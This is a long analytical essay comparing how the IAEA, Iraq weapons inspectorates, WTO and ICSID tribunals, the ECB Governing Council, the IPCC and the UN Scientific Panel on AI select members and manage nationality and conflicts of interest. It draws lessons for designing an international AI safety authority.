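The IAEA's Statute uses technical merit to choose some of the states on the agency's Board. The outgoing Board designates the ten member states "most advanced in the technology of atomic energy", including the production of source materials such as uranium. It then adds the most advanced member state from each of the Statute's eight regions not represented among the ten. This usually produces 13 designated seats, which last one year. The General Conference elects the other 22 members for two years, with regard to regional balance.

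The Statute does not require the people in those seats to know anything about reactors. Each government sends a governor, often an ambassador, who speaks and votes for it on the Board. The rule for those seats guarantees that governments with large nuclear industries take part in decisions, and it also gives them a say, but no veto, over their own inspections. Radio Farda reported that in November 2025 the Board voted 19 to three, with 12 abstentions, to demand that Iran provide information and access without delay. Russia and China, both major nuclear powers, voted against.

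For AI, a similar rule would make the United States and China near-permanent members and add the strongest AI country in each of the other regions. That might suit a council of states that sets the authority's budget. But it would be a poor way to choose the people who hold the safety veto, because a country's technical standing does not make its representative competent, and the most advanced states have the most to lose from a stop.

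### Lent and hired inspectors in Iraq

After the Gulf War of 1991, the Security Council created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. Most people who knew how such weapons worked were government employees, so UNSCOM borrowed them, and their home governments usually kept paying them. UNSCOM had a team in Iraq within about two months of its creation, which it could hardly have managed by advertising posts. By 1995 its specialists had gathered enough evidence, much of it about imported material for growing bacteria, to make Iraq admit that it had produced biological weapons agents.

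This arrangement divided inspectors' loyalties, as secondment had in the UN Secretariat, but in a much more dangerous setting. Iraq had long accused the inspectors of spying. In early 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence services had used UNSCOM's work to eavesdrop on Iraq's leadership for their own purposes. After that, inspectors who had never passed information to a government had trouble proving it.

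Iraq had also tried to choose inspectors by nationality, expelling the Americans in late 1997. UNSCOM's head, the Australian diplomat Richard Butler, withdrew nearly all the other inspectors rather than continue without them, and the whole team returned about a week later after Russian mediation. The withdrawal denied Iraq the benefit of a selective ban, but it also suspended the inspections, which Iraq may not have minded. Withdrawing inspectors would work better for an AI authority if no run could continue while they were away.

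The Security Council replaced UNSCOM in December 1999 with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC). The UN contracted and paid UNMOVIC's inspectors, and its Charter barred them from taking instructions from governments. Hans Blix, the Swedish diplomat who led it, recruited from more countries than UNSCOM had and trained a reserve of experts who kept their ordinary jobs until he needed them. He accepted intelligence from governments but refused to give them any in return.

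| | UNSCOM | UNMOVIC |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors' employer | Mostly their home governments | The UN |
| Gain | Weapons specialists available at once | A much weaker tie to any government |
| Cost | Suspicion that inspectors served their own states | Time spent on recruitment and training, and the loss of some experienced people |

UNMOVIC carried out more than 700 inspections between November 2002 and March 2003 and found no stockpiles of banned weapons. Neither did the US-led survey that followed the invasion. The survey supports UNMOVIC's conclusion but is a weak test of its skill, because an incompetent team would also have found no stockpiles in a country that had none. UNMOVIC's work on the Al Samoud 2 missile is a better test. It found that the missile exceeded the permitted range of 150 km and supervised the destruction of about 70 of them. UNSCOM had the harder task of uncovering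 a programme that Iraq was hiding, so the two records do not show which body had the better inspectors.

An AI authority could copy Blix's reserve. Model evaluators could train together every year, keep their regular jobs and move onto the authority's payroll for each inspection. Like secondment, this would suit technical staff better than voting members. It would also keep the evaluators' knowledge up to date, which matters more in AI than it did for missiles.

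### Four ways to exclude nationals

Under the IAEA's rules, a state decides whether to refuse an inspector. A rule that excludes a state's nationals applies even if no one objects to the person, and it usually protects the other side. The International Court of Justice does the opposite by letting a state with no national on the bench add a judge for the case.

| Body | Who may not take part | What remains possible |
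|---|---|---|
| WTO panels | Citizens of the parties and of third parties to the dispute | The parties can agree to waive the rule |
| Investment tribunals under ICSID | Nationals of the state being sued or of the investor's state may not form a majority | A minority may sit, and the limit lapses if the parties agree on every arbitrator |
| Challenge inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention | Nationals of the requesting state and of the inspected state | The requesting state may propose an observer |
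| UN human rights treaty bodies | A member whose own state is under review | The member stays on the committee and takes part in other reviews |

Article 8.3 of the WTO's dispute rules can exclude a large share of potential panellists because it covers citizens of third parties as well as citizens of the parties. A third party is a state with a substantial interest in someone else's dispute, and large trading powers often join disputes as third parties. If the European Union is involved, the rule covers citizens of all its member states. A dispute between the United States and the EU with China and Japan as third parties would exclude citizens of 30 countries. But panellists may be serving officials of any other government. The rule can therefore exclude an independent American professor and admit a trade diplomat whose country has much the same interest as one of the parties. The WTO's Appellate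 Body had no such exclusion, so its American members could hear cases involving the United States.

The nationality rules at ICSID, the World Bank's centre for disputes between foreign investors and states, mainly prevent either side's nationals from controlling the result. On a tribunal of three, at most one arbitrator may come from the two countries concerned unless the parties agree on all three. Arbitrators of any nationality may still lean towards the side that appointed them, as in Puig and Strezhnev's experiment.

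Under the chemical weapons treaty, a state that suspects another of a violation can demand a challenge inspection. The accusing state may propose an observer, who may be one of its own nationals, but the inspectors must come from other countries. This rule has been little tested, because no state requested a challenge inspection in the treaty's first 25 years.

The treaty bodies use recusal, which leaves the member in office. For a body formed for one dispute, such as a WTO panel, a bar on appointment has nearly the same effect as recusal. But on a permanent board, a bar would exclude an American from every decision, including those about Chinese or French developers, while recusal would exclude them only from cases about American developers.

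### What a bar would cost

Suppose a nine-member AI board reserves three seats for people with experience of frontier training and fills the other six with safety engineers and good general judges. Assume that there are 30 candidates for the first group and 200 for the second, that quality in each is spread evenly from 0 to 100, and that the authority always picks the best. The expected average quality of the best k people out of N is

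100 × (1 − (k + 1) / (2 × (N + 1))).

The host state's shares in this table are invented.

| Seats | Candidates | Average without a bar | Barred as host-state nationals | Average with a bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three frontier seats | 30 | 94 | 18 (60%) | 85 |
| The same, if the host state dominates more | 30 | 94 | 24 (80%) | 71 |
| Six other seats | 200 | 98 | 40 (20%) | 98 |

Nearly all the loss is in the frontier seats. Averaged over the whole board, it is about three points in the first case and eight in the second, but these averages understate the damage, since the six other members would rely on the three frontier members to explain what a training run involves. If the authority barred nationals of both leading AI states and only three frontier candidates remained, it would have to take all of them, and their average score would be 50.

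The estimate assumes that host-state candidates are no better or worse than the others. If the host state has most of the best people, the loss of talent is greater. If governments would have chosen members for diplomatic reasons anyway, the loss is smaller, because some of the excluded candidates would never have reached the board. The rule for challenge inspections can also exclude needed expertise. If China demanded an inspection of an American laboratory, the team could include no American or Chinese nationals, and might have very few people who had worked on models as large as the laboratory's.

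Recusal is less restrictive, but how much less depends on where the cases come from. If 70% of the authority's cases concerned developers in one host state, a member from that state who withdrew from all of them would vote in only 30%. On a human rights committee that reviews many countries, a member who withdraws from cases about their own state misses only a few. An AI board could still question the withdrawn member at a hearing, but one withdrawal would leave eight voters, so the board would need a rule for breaking ties.

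### What a passport misses

A rule that excludes a state's nationals would still admit many specialists in frontier training who have a stake in an inspection's result.

| | Recent job at a host-state developer | No such job |
|---|---|---|
| Host-state nationals | 30 | 10 |
| Other nationals | 30 | 30 |

A nationality bar excludes 40 people, including ten who have not recently worked for any of these developers, and half of the 60 candidates it leaves have recently worked for one. Excluding everyone with a recent job at a developer would remove those ties but leave only 40 specialists. Requiring members to recuse themselves from cases about a former employer would keep the other specialists eligible. But a member who owns shares in one developer could still vote on whether to stop its rival, so members should have to sell such shares before taking office.

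Experts can also depend on a developer or a host state without working for either. A professor in a third country may rely on a developer for research grants, consulting fees or free computing time, and a government institute may rely on the host state for access to models. A foreign researcher living in the host state may be more vulnerable to pressure from its government than a citizen, because the government can refuse to renew the researcher's visa but cannot normally expel its own citizens.

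Guidelines that the heads of the UN treaty bodies endorsed in 2012 list several possible sources of a conflict of interest besides nationality, including residence, past and present employment, membership of organisations, and family ties. These are harder to check than nationality. Finding a grant that a developer paid through a foundation may take weeks, while verifying a passport takes a minute. Members of an AI authority should therefore declare their income and research funding for the previous few years. An outside auditor should check the declarations, and members who deliberately omit something should be removed from office.

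## The European Central Bank: national governors and the Executive Board

The European Central Bank (ECB) sets interest rates for the 21 countries that use the euro. One rate rarely suits them all, because a country with high inflation usually needs a higher rate than one in recession. The ECB's Governing Council makes the decision. Its 27 members are the 21 governors of the national central banks and the six members of the Executive Board, which runs the ECB from day to day. All 27 are supposed to decide for the euro area as a whole, although the governors hold national office.

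### Two kinds of member

The rules for both groups are in EUR-Lex's *Statute of the European System of Central Banks* (2016).

| | National governors | Executive Board members |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints them | Their own country | The leaders of EU governments, by qualified majority |
| Term | At least five years | Eight years |
| Second term | Allowed, unless national law forbids it | Never |
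| Who can start a removal | National authorities | The Governing Council or the Board itself |
| What the EU's Court of Justice does | Reviews the removal if the governor or the Governing Council challenges it | Decides whether to remove the member |
| Vote on interest rates | Rotates | Permanent |

A qualified majority requires broad support among states, but no single state can block an appointment, as one could under the consensus rule that left the WTO's Appellate Body without members. Board members must have recognised standing and professional experience in monetary or banking matters. Unlike many governors, they do not have to seek reappointment.

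Article 7 of the Statute bars governors and Executive Board members from seeking or taking instructions from governments, EU institutions or anyone else, and governments promise not to try to influence them. This closely resembles the rule for UN staff, but the Statute also requires each country's law to give its governor the minimum term and limit the grounds for dismissal. A country must satisfy the requirements on central bank independence before it can adopt the euro (Smits 2020, *A National Measure Annulled by the European Court of Justice*).

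An AI authority could copy the ECB by seating the heads of national AI institutes beside full-time independent members. The heads could draw on their institutes' staff and their own knowledge of domestic developers. The treaty would need to protect their tenure in their national posts as well as forbid them to take instructions, because their governments could otherwise dismiss them from those posts.

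### The governor whom Latvia suspended

In February 2018 Latvia's anti-corruption office barred the central bank governor, Ilmārs Rimšēvičs, from his duties while it investigated him for bribery. It also ordered him to pay a surety and not to leave the country without permission. Prosecutors later accused him of taking about €250,000 and a trip from a local bank in exchange for help with regulators, according to BloombergQuint's *ECB Wins Top Court Fight With Latvia Over Ban on Rimsevics*. He denied wrongdoing. His suspension left Latvia without a vote at the ECB's policy meetings, according to *Latvia violated EU law in removing ECB policymaker, court rules*.

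Rimšēvičs and the ECB both took Latvia to the Court of Justice. Under the Statute, a country may dismiss its governor only for serious misconduct or if the governor no longer meets the conditions for the job. Latvia had temporarily banned Rimšēvičs from acting as governor, so the judges first had to decide whether this counted as a dismissal. They held that it did, because otherwise a government could evade the rule by suspending its governor until the term ended.

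The judges left guilt to the Latvian courts and accepted that an investigation might justify suspending a governor, for example to stop him from obstructing it. But Latvia had to show sufficient indications of serious misconduct. It offered no evidence of bribery in its written case, and the supporting documents that the Court's president then requested contained none either. The Court annulled the ban on 26 February 2019 (Court of Justice of the European Union, *The Court annuls the decision suspending the Governor of the Central Bank*, 2019). This was a stronger remedy than anyone had asked for. As Smits points out, EU courts do not normally strike down national measures directly, and neither the ECB nor the Court's adviser had argued that the Court could do so here.

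A Latvian court convicted Rimšēvičs of bribery in December 2023 and sentenced him to six years in prison (Central Banking's *Latvian ex-governor Rimšēvičs sentenced to six years in prison*). An appeals court upheld the sentence on 1 September 2026, and he still denies the charges, according to Daily Baltic's *Appeals court upholds prison sentences in Rimšēvičs bribery case* (2026). The case shows a risk of the protection, since the 2019 judgment let a man whom two courts have since found corrupt resume his duties until his term ended that December. The conviction doesn't show that the 2019 judges were wrong, because they could assess only what Latvia had given them.

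The judgment also came a year after the suspension. If a state detained a member of an AI authority just before a vote on that state's leading developer, a ruling a year later would come too late. The authority would need a tribunal that could give a provisional ruling within days. The authority should also let members vote remotely, because the Court annulled only the ban on performing duties, not the travel restriction.

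### How the votes rotate

Until 2015 every member of the Governing Council had a vote at every meeting. EU leaders had agreed in 2003 to cap the number of voting governors at 15, so that the Council could still decide efficiently as more countries joined, according to the European Parliament's summary of their decision. The cap took effect when Lithuania became the 19th member of the euro area. With the 21 governors of 2026, the system works like this:

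1. Rank the countries by a weighted average of two shares. A country's share of the euro area's economic output counts for five-sixths, and its share of the total balance sheet of banks and similar institutions counts for one-sixth.
2. Put the top five in the first group. These are Germany, France, Italy, Spain and the Netherlands, and their governors share four votes.
3. Put the other 16 governors in the second group, where they share 11 votes.
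4. List each group by the alphabetical order of the countries' names in their own languages, pick a random starting point, and move the votes along the list every month.

In any month, one governor from the first group and five from the second have no vote. (Baez Seara and Deyanova (2026), in *A new member at the table*, put the second figure at four, which was correct until Bulgaria joined the euro area in January.) A governor from a large country therefore votes 80% of the time and one from a smaller country about 69%. The six Board members always vote.

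If another country joined the euro area, a third group would be added. The second group would then contain half of all governors, rounded up, and share eight votes, while the remaining governors would form the third group and share three.

| Governors | Five largest countries | Second group | Third group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 (before Bulgaria joined) | 4 votes, 80% of the time | 15 share 11 votes, 73% | none |
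| 21 (2026) | 4 votes, 80% | 16 share 11 votes, 69% | none |
| 22 | 4 votes, 80% | 11 share 8 votes, 73% | 6 share 3 votes, 50% |
| 27 (every EU state) | 4 votes, 80% | 14 share 8 votes, 57% | 8 share 3 votes, 38% |

The next enlargement would therefore take away a large share of the smallest countries' votes, give medium-sized countries slightly more and leave the largest countries' votes unchanged.

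Governors without a vote still attend, receive all the documents and may speak. The Governing Council usually decides by consensus, so Baez Seara and Deyanova suggest that a chance to argue may matter as much as a vote. Keeping the right to speak probably made the cut in votes easier for small countries to accept. Rotation can't have made meetings much shorter, because all 27 members can still speak.

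The cap matters more for the balance of power if members do vote. Without it, the governors of the 16 smaller countries would have 16 of 27 votes, two more than a majority requires. With it, they have 11 of 21, a majority only if all of them agree. Without the cap, the Board would also have lost influence as the euro area grew. In the recitals to the 2003 decision, printed in Spain's official gazette (BOE, 2004), EU leaders justified the Board's permanent votes by saying that its members are appointed at European level and work for the whole euro area.

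The US Federal Reserve has a similar arrangement. According to the ECB's *Rotation of voting rights in the Governing Council* (2014), seven of the 12 voters on the Fed's rate-setting committee are members of its central board, and the head of the New York branch has a permanent vote. The other 11 branch heads take turns, each voting every second or third year.

Rotating votes suits interest rates because a governor who has no vote at one meeting can help correct the decision a few weeks later, but a decision to let a dangerous training run start may be impossible to correct. The ECB also publishes a calendar showing who votes each month. If an AI authority did the same, a developer could submit its plan when the strictest members had no vote. The authority could instead draw the voting members by lot after each case arrived, and let the other members question the developer and comment.

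The ECB also uses a different voting rule for some financial matters, such as its capital and the distribution of profits. Governors' votes are weighted by their central banks' shares in the ECB's capital, and Executive Board members' votes have zero weight. Bulgaria's central bank has paid in €105.9 million of about €9 billion, so its governor has a little over 1% of the votes on these matters. An AI authority could likewise give the states that pay most of its budget more say over the budget, without giving them extra votes on training runs.

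### The custom behind the Board seats

No rule reserves a Board seat for any country, but Germany, France and Italy have always held one, according to a Politico report relayed by the Bulgarian site Investor.bg, apart from gaps between appointments. Spain, the fourth-largest economy, held a seat from the beginning until 2012, when its member's term ended and EU leaders gave the place to Yves Mersch of Luxembourg. The European Parliament had voted against Mersch because there was no woman on the Board, but its opinion was not binding.

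Spain was seeking a rescue for its banks that year and had little to bargain with. Its exclusion suggests that the custom depends on a country's current influence as well as its size. Spain regained a seat in 2018 with Luis de Guindos, its economy minister until that spring. His eight-year term shielded him from reappointment pressure, but the Statute does not require a gap between serving in a government and joining the Board.

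When de Guindos left in mid-2026, Boris Vujčić of Croatia succeeded him and Spain again had no seat. This strengthened its claim to the presidency, which no Spaniard had held, as the Greek newspaper Ta Nea (2026) pointed out in February. On 26 November EU leaders picked Pablo Hernández de Cos, a former governor of the Bank of Spain, to succeed Christine Lagarde as president, and Laurence Boone of France and Markus Brunnermeier of Germany to join the Board. The Netherlands had wanted its own former central bank governor, Klaas Knot, but gave way that day (Cyprus Mail, *Spain’s De Cos to take over as ECB president from Lagarde*, 2026). The leaders must still consult the European Parliament and the Governing Council before making the appointments final.

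Governments bargained over the portfolios as well as the seats. Germany wanted Brunnermeier, a Princeton professor, as chief economist, and France is to get the markets portfolio, according to The Straits Times' *Spain’s Pablo Hernandez de Cos poised to succeed Christine Lagarde*. Germany has never held the presidency and had little chance this time, partly because Germans already lead the European Commission and the ECB's banking supervision. Governments were evidently balancing nationalities across several institutions.

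The bargain does not seem to have sacrificed much merit. All three have strong records in economics, and Hernández de Cos had come first in a Financial Times poll on the succession, with Knot second. Large countries have many qualified economists, so reserving a seat for a large country sacrifices little. An AI authority would sacrifice more if the state with the reserved seat had few people who understood how frontier models are trained.

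Once Brunnermeier starts in June 2027, all five of the largest economies will have a national on the Board, and Croatia will hold the sixth seat. Nationals of those five countries will then cast nine of the 21 votes each month, four as governors and five as Board members, while nationals of the other 16 countries will cast 12. The rotation table covers only governors, so it makes the large countries look weaker than they are. How much this matters depends on whether Board members set their nationality aside.

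Boone may have to show that she can be impartial about France. She will probably oversee market operations at a time when investors worry about French debt, and the ECB might have to decide whether to support French bonds. The Statute bars Board members from voting on their own pay but has no comparable rule for decisions that mainly affect their own country. Boone will also be the only woman on the Governing Council after Lagarde leaves. Each of the 21 countries chooses one governor, so nobody is responsible for the Council's overall balance.

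### Leaving early to choose who appoints the successor

Lagarde's term runs until October 2027, but she will step down on 7 February. Isabel Schnabel, the Board's German member, intends to leave on 3 January (The Brussels Times' *EU Council seeks Hernández de Cos as ECB president* (2026)), which would leave Germany without a seat for about five months.

Lagarde said she was leaving because she wanted to speak freely about world affairs, according to Inquisitr's *Pablo Hernández de Cos beats Klaas Knot to succeed Christine Lagarde*. In February the Financial Times had quoted a person familiar with her thinking who gave another reason, as Ta Nea relays. The person said she wanted Emmanuel Macron, the outgoing French president, and the German chancellor to choose her successor before the French election in April 2027. Both reasons may be true. Her departure lets today's leaders make an appointment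 in which Macron's successor would otherwise have taken part.

The Statute makes a well-timed early departure from the Board more valuable than it need be, because the replacement gets a full eight years. At the International Court of Justice, a replacement serves only the rest of the departing judge's term. Under that rule, Hernández de Cos would have served until October, and the leaders in office at that point would have made the eight-year appointment. An AI authority with single terms would need the same rule to stop members from timing their departure to suit one side.

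### Whether governors follow conditions at home

The ECB's official position is that its members look at the euro area as a whole. Researchers cannot check this as directly as they can for international judges, because the ECB doesn't publish individual votes. They have to infer members' motives from the interest rates the ECB sets or from what members say in public.

Many of these studies start from a Taylor rule, a simple formula for the interest rate that an economy needs. In its best-known form,

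i = r + π + 0.5(π − 2) + 0.5y,

where r is the normal interest rate after inflation, π is inflation, 2 is the inflation target, and y is how far output is above its normal level, all in per cent. Each extra point of inflation raises the recommended rate by 1.5 points. A country with 4% inflation therefore needs a rate three points higher than one with 2%, if they are otherwise alike.

Suppose one country has half of the euro area's economy and 1% inflation, while four smaller countries share the other half and each have 3%. Average inflation is 2%, which is on target. Governors who follow the average will see no reason to raise rates, but if they follow conditions at home, four out of five will want a higher rate. If differences between countries affected interest rates even after allowing for the average, that would therefore suggest governors were responding to conditions at home.

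Heinemann and Hüfner (2002), in *Is the View from the Eurotower Purely European?*, looked for a regional influence on the ECB's rate decisions in the euro's first years. They estimated how the ECB's rate responded to economic conditions, including divergence between regions, and used a second model to estimate the probability of a rate change. They reported "first weak support" for a regional influence, which they changed to "some first support" in the version published as Heinemann and Huefner (2004). They had few rate changes to work with, so the result is better treated as a hint than as a measure of how strongly governors favour their own regions.

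A fuller test compares models of how the Council as a whole sets interest rates. Researchers can calculate each member's desired rate twice, using national conditions and then euro-area conditions. They then combine these rates under different assumptions, such as a dominant president, a majority vote or bargaining, and see which combination comes closest to the actual rate. But several models can produce similar rates, and the one that fits best may still not describe how the Council reached its decision.

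A close fit between the ECB's interest rate and a country's economy shows that the country benefited from the decision, but not that it influenced it. Wächter, Proaño and Peña (2024), in *How Fitting is "one-size-fits-all"?*, calculated hypothetical Taylor rates for 11 countries to examine how well the common rate suited each of them. Before the financial crisis, the ECB's rate seems to have suited Germany well, and afterwards it seems to have suited the weaker economies better, although Germany had much the same representation in both periods.

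Researchers can use speeches to link a bias to particular people. They can score how strongly each speech leans towards higher or lower rates and test whether inflation and growth in the speaker's own country help to explain the differences. But a governor speaking to a home audience will naturally talk about the home economy, and may still base their vote on the euro-area average.

Heinemann and Hüfner's weak evidence does not show how much a governor's nationality shifts a vote. Even a large bias might do limited harm at the ECB, because governors from high-inflation and low-inflation countries would push interest rates in opposite directions. An AI board could not count on this, because its members' biases would add up if several came from states with frontier developers and wanted those developers left alone.

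### Secret votes

The Statute makes the Governing Council's proceedings confidential and lets the Council decide whether to publish the outcome. The Council announces its rate decisions and publishes summaries of the discussion, but does not disclose who argued or voted for what.

Secrecy protects governors most. A governor who votes for a painful rate rise and needs reappointment next year can blame the majority, and the government can't easily prove otherwise. But the protection is incomplete. Twenty-six colleagues know what the governor said, and a governor who wants to please the government can tell it what they said. Many governors also make their views plain in speeches.

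Because the European Central Bank does not publish votes by name, the public cannot tell whether a governor consistently votes for one country's interests. Even a parliament deciding whether to reappoint a governor may know little about the governor's work in Frankfurt. The Federal Reserve does publish votes by name, so researchers can test directly whether regional bank presidents respond to unemployment in their own regions.

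The case for permanent secrecy would be weaker at an AI authority whose members all served single terms, and secrecy would do more harm there. Anyone can compare euro-area inflation, which was 4% in October 2026, with the ECB's 2% target and hold the Council responsible as a group. An authority that stops training runs would have no comparable figure, so outsiders would have to judge its members by their votes and reasons. The authority should therefore eventually publish both.

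## Scientific panels: the IPCC and the UN panel on AI

Scientific panels cannot set interest rates or stop training runs, so governments have less to fear from their members. States still negotiated from March to August 2025 over how the UN should choose 40 experts for its AI panel, and the United States later voted against the 40 it picked. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which has assessed climate research since 1988 and has 195 member states, is the obvious model for such a panel. The IPCC relies on governments much more than the AI panel does, both to find its scientists and to approve the summaries of their reports.

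### How the IPCC chooses its authors

IPCC authors are volunteers. For the seventh assessment, the IPCC (2025) appointed 664 authors and review editors from 3,771 nominees, slightly more than one in six. The assessment's main reports should start to appear in mid-2028.

Governments screen candidates for the IPCC first. Scientists apply to a national focal point, often the ministry responsible for the environment or meteorology, or someone else puts them forward. The focal point sends only some of these names to the IPCC (Tandon, 2025, *IPCC's seventh assessment has record-high representation from global south*). Observer organisations and members of the IPCC's Bureau can also nominate people (EMWIS, *Call for nominations*).

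The Bureau then selects the authors. It consists of the chair, the vice-chairs and the co-chairs of three working groups, and member governments elect it with regard to regional balance. For the seventh assessment, the three groups' bureaux reviewed the nominations and presented their list in July 2025, according to an IPCC letter. Governments therefore influence who is nominated and elect the people who choose among the nominees, but no government can appoint an author.

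| | Sixth assessment | Seventh assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Experts appointed | 721 | 664 |
| From developing countries and economies in transition | 44% | 51% |
| Women | 33% | 46% |
| Working at American institutions | 74 | 55 |

The balance has shifted in smaller reports too. For a special report on cities, the IPCC chose 97 experts from 1,201 nominations, and 54.6% of those selected came from developing countries or economies in transition.

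The number of American authors fell after Donald Trump pulled the United States out of an IPCC meeting in China in February 2025 and ordered scientists at the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, a federal agency, to stop most work on IPCC assessments. The agency had eight authors in the sixth assessment and has one in the seventh, listed as retiring in April 2025. The United States still has 55 authors, including foreigners at American institutions, and only Britain has more, with 59. Observer organisations probably nominated some of the 55, which they could do without the government's help. An AI authority would need a similar second route for nominations, or a hostile government could keep its nationals off the board by nominating nobody.

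### Balance on paper and influence in the team

The IPCC's regional shares depend on whether authors are counted by citizenship or by where they work. Tandon found, in an analysis published by Carbon Brief, that half of the new authors are citizens of countries in the global south but only 42% work there. Of the 59 authors at British institutions, 28 are citizens of other countries. Saudi Arabia has 13 authors working there, but only five authors are Saudi citizens. IPCC scientists have told Carbon Brief that experts from the global south often find it easier to apply through a northern institution.

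One purpose of national balance is to include local knowledge, and a Kenyan scientist at a British university may know Kenya's climate and farms better than her British colleagues do. But if balance is also supposed to build research capacity in Kenya, her appointment does little for it, because her employer is British. An AI authority should decide which purpose balance serves before it chooses how to count members' nationalities.

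Europe has more than 200 IPCC authors, South America about 80 and Africa about 70. The report on the impacts of climate change has the highest share of authors from institutions in the Global South, and the report on physical science has the lowest. This is probably because climate modelling needs expensive computers and long-established research groups, which poorer countries are less likely to have. They are even less likely to have the computers and research groups needed for frontier AI.

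None of these figures shows whether a balanced team writes a better chapter. Finding out would require comparing similar chapters by differently mixed teams, and the IPCC does not assign authors at random. The figures also do not measure influence within a team, such as who writes the first draft or whose objections lead to changes. Authors with research assistants and light teaching loads can do more of this unpaid work. The IPCC's record is therefore evidence that a large scientific body can become more balanced, but not that balance improved the science or gave the new authors an equal say.

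However good the IPCC's authors are, governments agree on the outline of each report, comment on drafts and approve the summary for policymakers line by line. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, call this the IPCC's sharpest independence problem. Oweke, in *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, sees some benefit in giving governments such a role, because they are more likely to accept an institution that responds to their priorities. But he notes that approval has become harder as climate change has become more politicised, and that an assessment takes six to seven years. If governments had to approve each decision of an AI safety authority in this way, its members would be advisers, even if the authority had chosen them carefully.

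### Four versions of one paragraph

The General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI on 26 August 2025, in resolution 79/325. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity for three years. They write an annual report on the opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI, and shorter briefs when they see a need, but they may not prescribe policy.

Most of the rules on choosing members are in one paragraph, which changed repeatedly during the negotiations. The table compares three drafts of the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning*, including the third and fourth revisions, with the text that states adopted (UN General Assembly, 2025).

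| | Second revision | Third revision | Fourth revision | Adopted text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominations by states | "Due consideration" to these and other nominations | The same | No mention | "Due consideration" to these, no mention of others |
| Limit of two members | None | Per nationality | Per affiliation | Per nationality or affiliation |
| UN employees | No rule | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded |
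| Disclosure of conflicts of interest | Encouraged | Required | Required | Required |
| Names sent to the Assembly | A "closed list" | A list | A list | A list |

Oweke, who negotiated for a bloc of 134 developing countries, explains some of these changes. The bloc wanted governments to have more say in nominations and a loose link through which they could guide the panel's administration and governance. Countries of the global north "fervently opposed" any channel for government influence. The adopted text looks like a compromise, since it restored state nominations but created no such link. The phrase "due consideration" does not oblige the secretary-general to pick a government's nominees.

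The limit on affiliation prevents one company from having ten employees on the panel, even if they hold enough different passports to meet the limit on nationality, which in turn prevents 20 Americans from joining from 20 universities. The adopted text does not limit how many members may come from one industry. *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, had recommended at most three experts with industry ties in each working group and a separate council through which companies could advise the panel, but states adopted neither recommendation.

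### From 2,600 applications to one list

The UN invited applications from 25 September to 31 October 2025 and received more than 2,600 from over 140 countries, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *FAQ*. Reviewers first assessed applicants' expertise in AI and related fields. The UN then assembled a group of 40, considering expertise, discipline, region, gender and level of development, as well as nominations by states. AP reported that three UN bodies carried out the review: the International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO and the UN's office for digital technologies.

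With so many applicants, a panel can balance nationalities with little loss of merit. If the quality of 2,600 applicants were spread evenly from 0 to 100, the best 40 would average 99.2. Reserving eight of the 40 seats for a region with only 100 applicants would lower the average to about 98.6. But this assumes that reviewers can recognise the best applicants, and they had about three months to assess all 2,600. The result also would not apply to the frontier seats on an AI board, where candidates are scarce.

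Secretary-General António Guterres announced the 40 names on 4 February 2026. The 19 women and 21 men came from 37 countries, with two each from the United States, China and Germany. Later that month the General Assembly appointed them by 117 votes to two, with two abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The United States and Paraguay voted against, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 member states did not vote.

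The Assembly voted on all 40 names at once, although the word "closed" had disappeared from the resolution. A single list protects the balance of the group because states cannot change a region's numbers by removing one member. It also prevents a majority from rejecting individual members whose views it dislikes. But a state with a serious objection to one person must either accept that person or withhold support from all 40.

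### The American and Ukrainian objections

The United States called the panel a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". AP quoted an American diplomat, Lauren Lovelace, as saying that her government would not cede authority over AI to bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence. She also complained about the "non-transparent way" in which the UN had chosen the members.

The complaint about authority does not fit this panel well, because the panel can only write reports. The United States had also let the Assembly adopt the founding resolution by consensus six months earlier. Its objection to the panel "as currently constituted" might mean that different members would have satisfied it, but the rest of its statement suggests otherwise. The United States did not vote for the list of members even though it included two American professors, Vipin Kumar and Martha Palmer.

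The complaint about transparency is fairer. The UN published its criteria for choosing members, but its reasons for preferring some candidates to others are harder to find. Outsiders can read the biographies of the 40 members but cannot compare them with the rejected applicants. The advisory committee at the International Criminal Court publishes its reasons for each candidate's grade. The UN could have published a short explanation of each appointment and the number of applicants who passed the first stage, broken down by region and type of expertise. Publishing an assessment of all 2,600 applicants would be excessive and might deter good people from applying.

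More independent reviewers would also have helped. All three reviewing bodies belong to the UN system, and one of them, the digital technologies office, is part of the Secretariat that Guterres leads. That office now also coordinates the panel's support staff. Oweke writes that governments had been unwilling to give it that role and had wanted to draw on experts from across the UN. Staff from the telecommunication union and UNESCO do take part.

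Ukraine supported the panel and joined a European Union statement welcoming it, but abstained because of the Russian member, Andrei Neznamov. Its representative said that Neznamov's close links with Russian institutions and his management of a leading state-owned bank raised concerns about a conflict of interest. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Panel Members* page lists him more narrowly as managing director of human-centric AI at Sberbank, the bank in question. He also chairs Russia's national commission on AI ethics.

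Ukraine has a point even on that narrower description, because someone who works for a state-owned bank has good reason not to offend the state. But a rule strict enough to exclude Neznamov would also exclude Japan's member, who chairs an expert committee on AI strategy under the Cabinet Office, and Australia's, who is a research director at the national science agency. Such people know how governments use AI and what governments can realistically regulate. Full disclosure of these ties may be enough for a panel of 40 that writes reports, but members of a nine-person board with a safety veto should have to give up government posts before they take their seats.

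### Employers that nationality limits miss

Guterres told reporters that all members would serve "independent of any government, company, or institution", according to AFP's *UN assembles first global AI panel, tapping Maria Ressa and Yoshua Bengio* (2026). Oweke points out that four of them have their main jobs at large American technology firms. These four can apparently be identified from the panel's list of members.

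| Member | Nationality | Employer |
|---|---|---|
| Joëlle Barral | French | Google DeepMind |
| Girmaw Abebe Tadesse | Ethiopian | Microsoft |
| Maximilian Nickel | German | Meta |
| Silvio Savarese | Italian | Salesforce |

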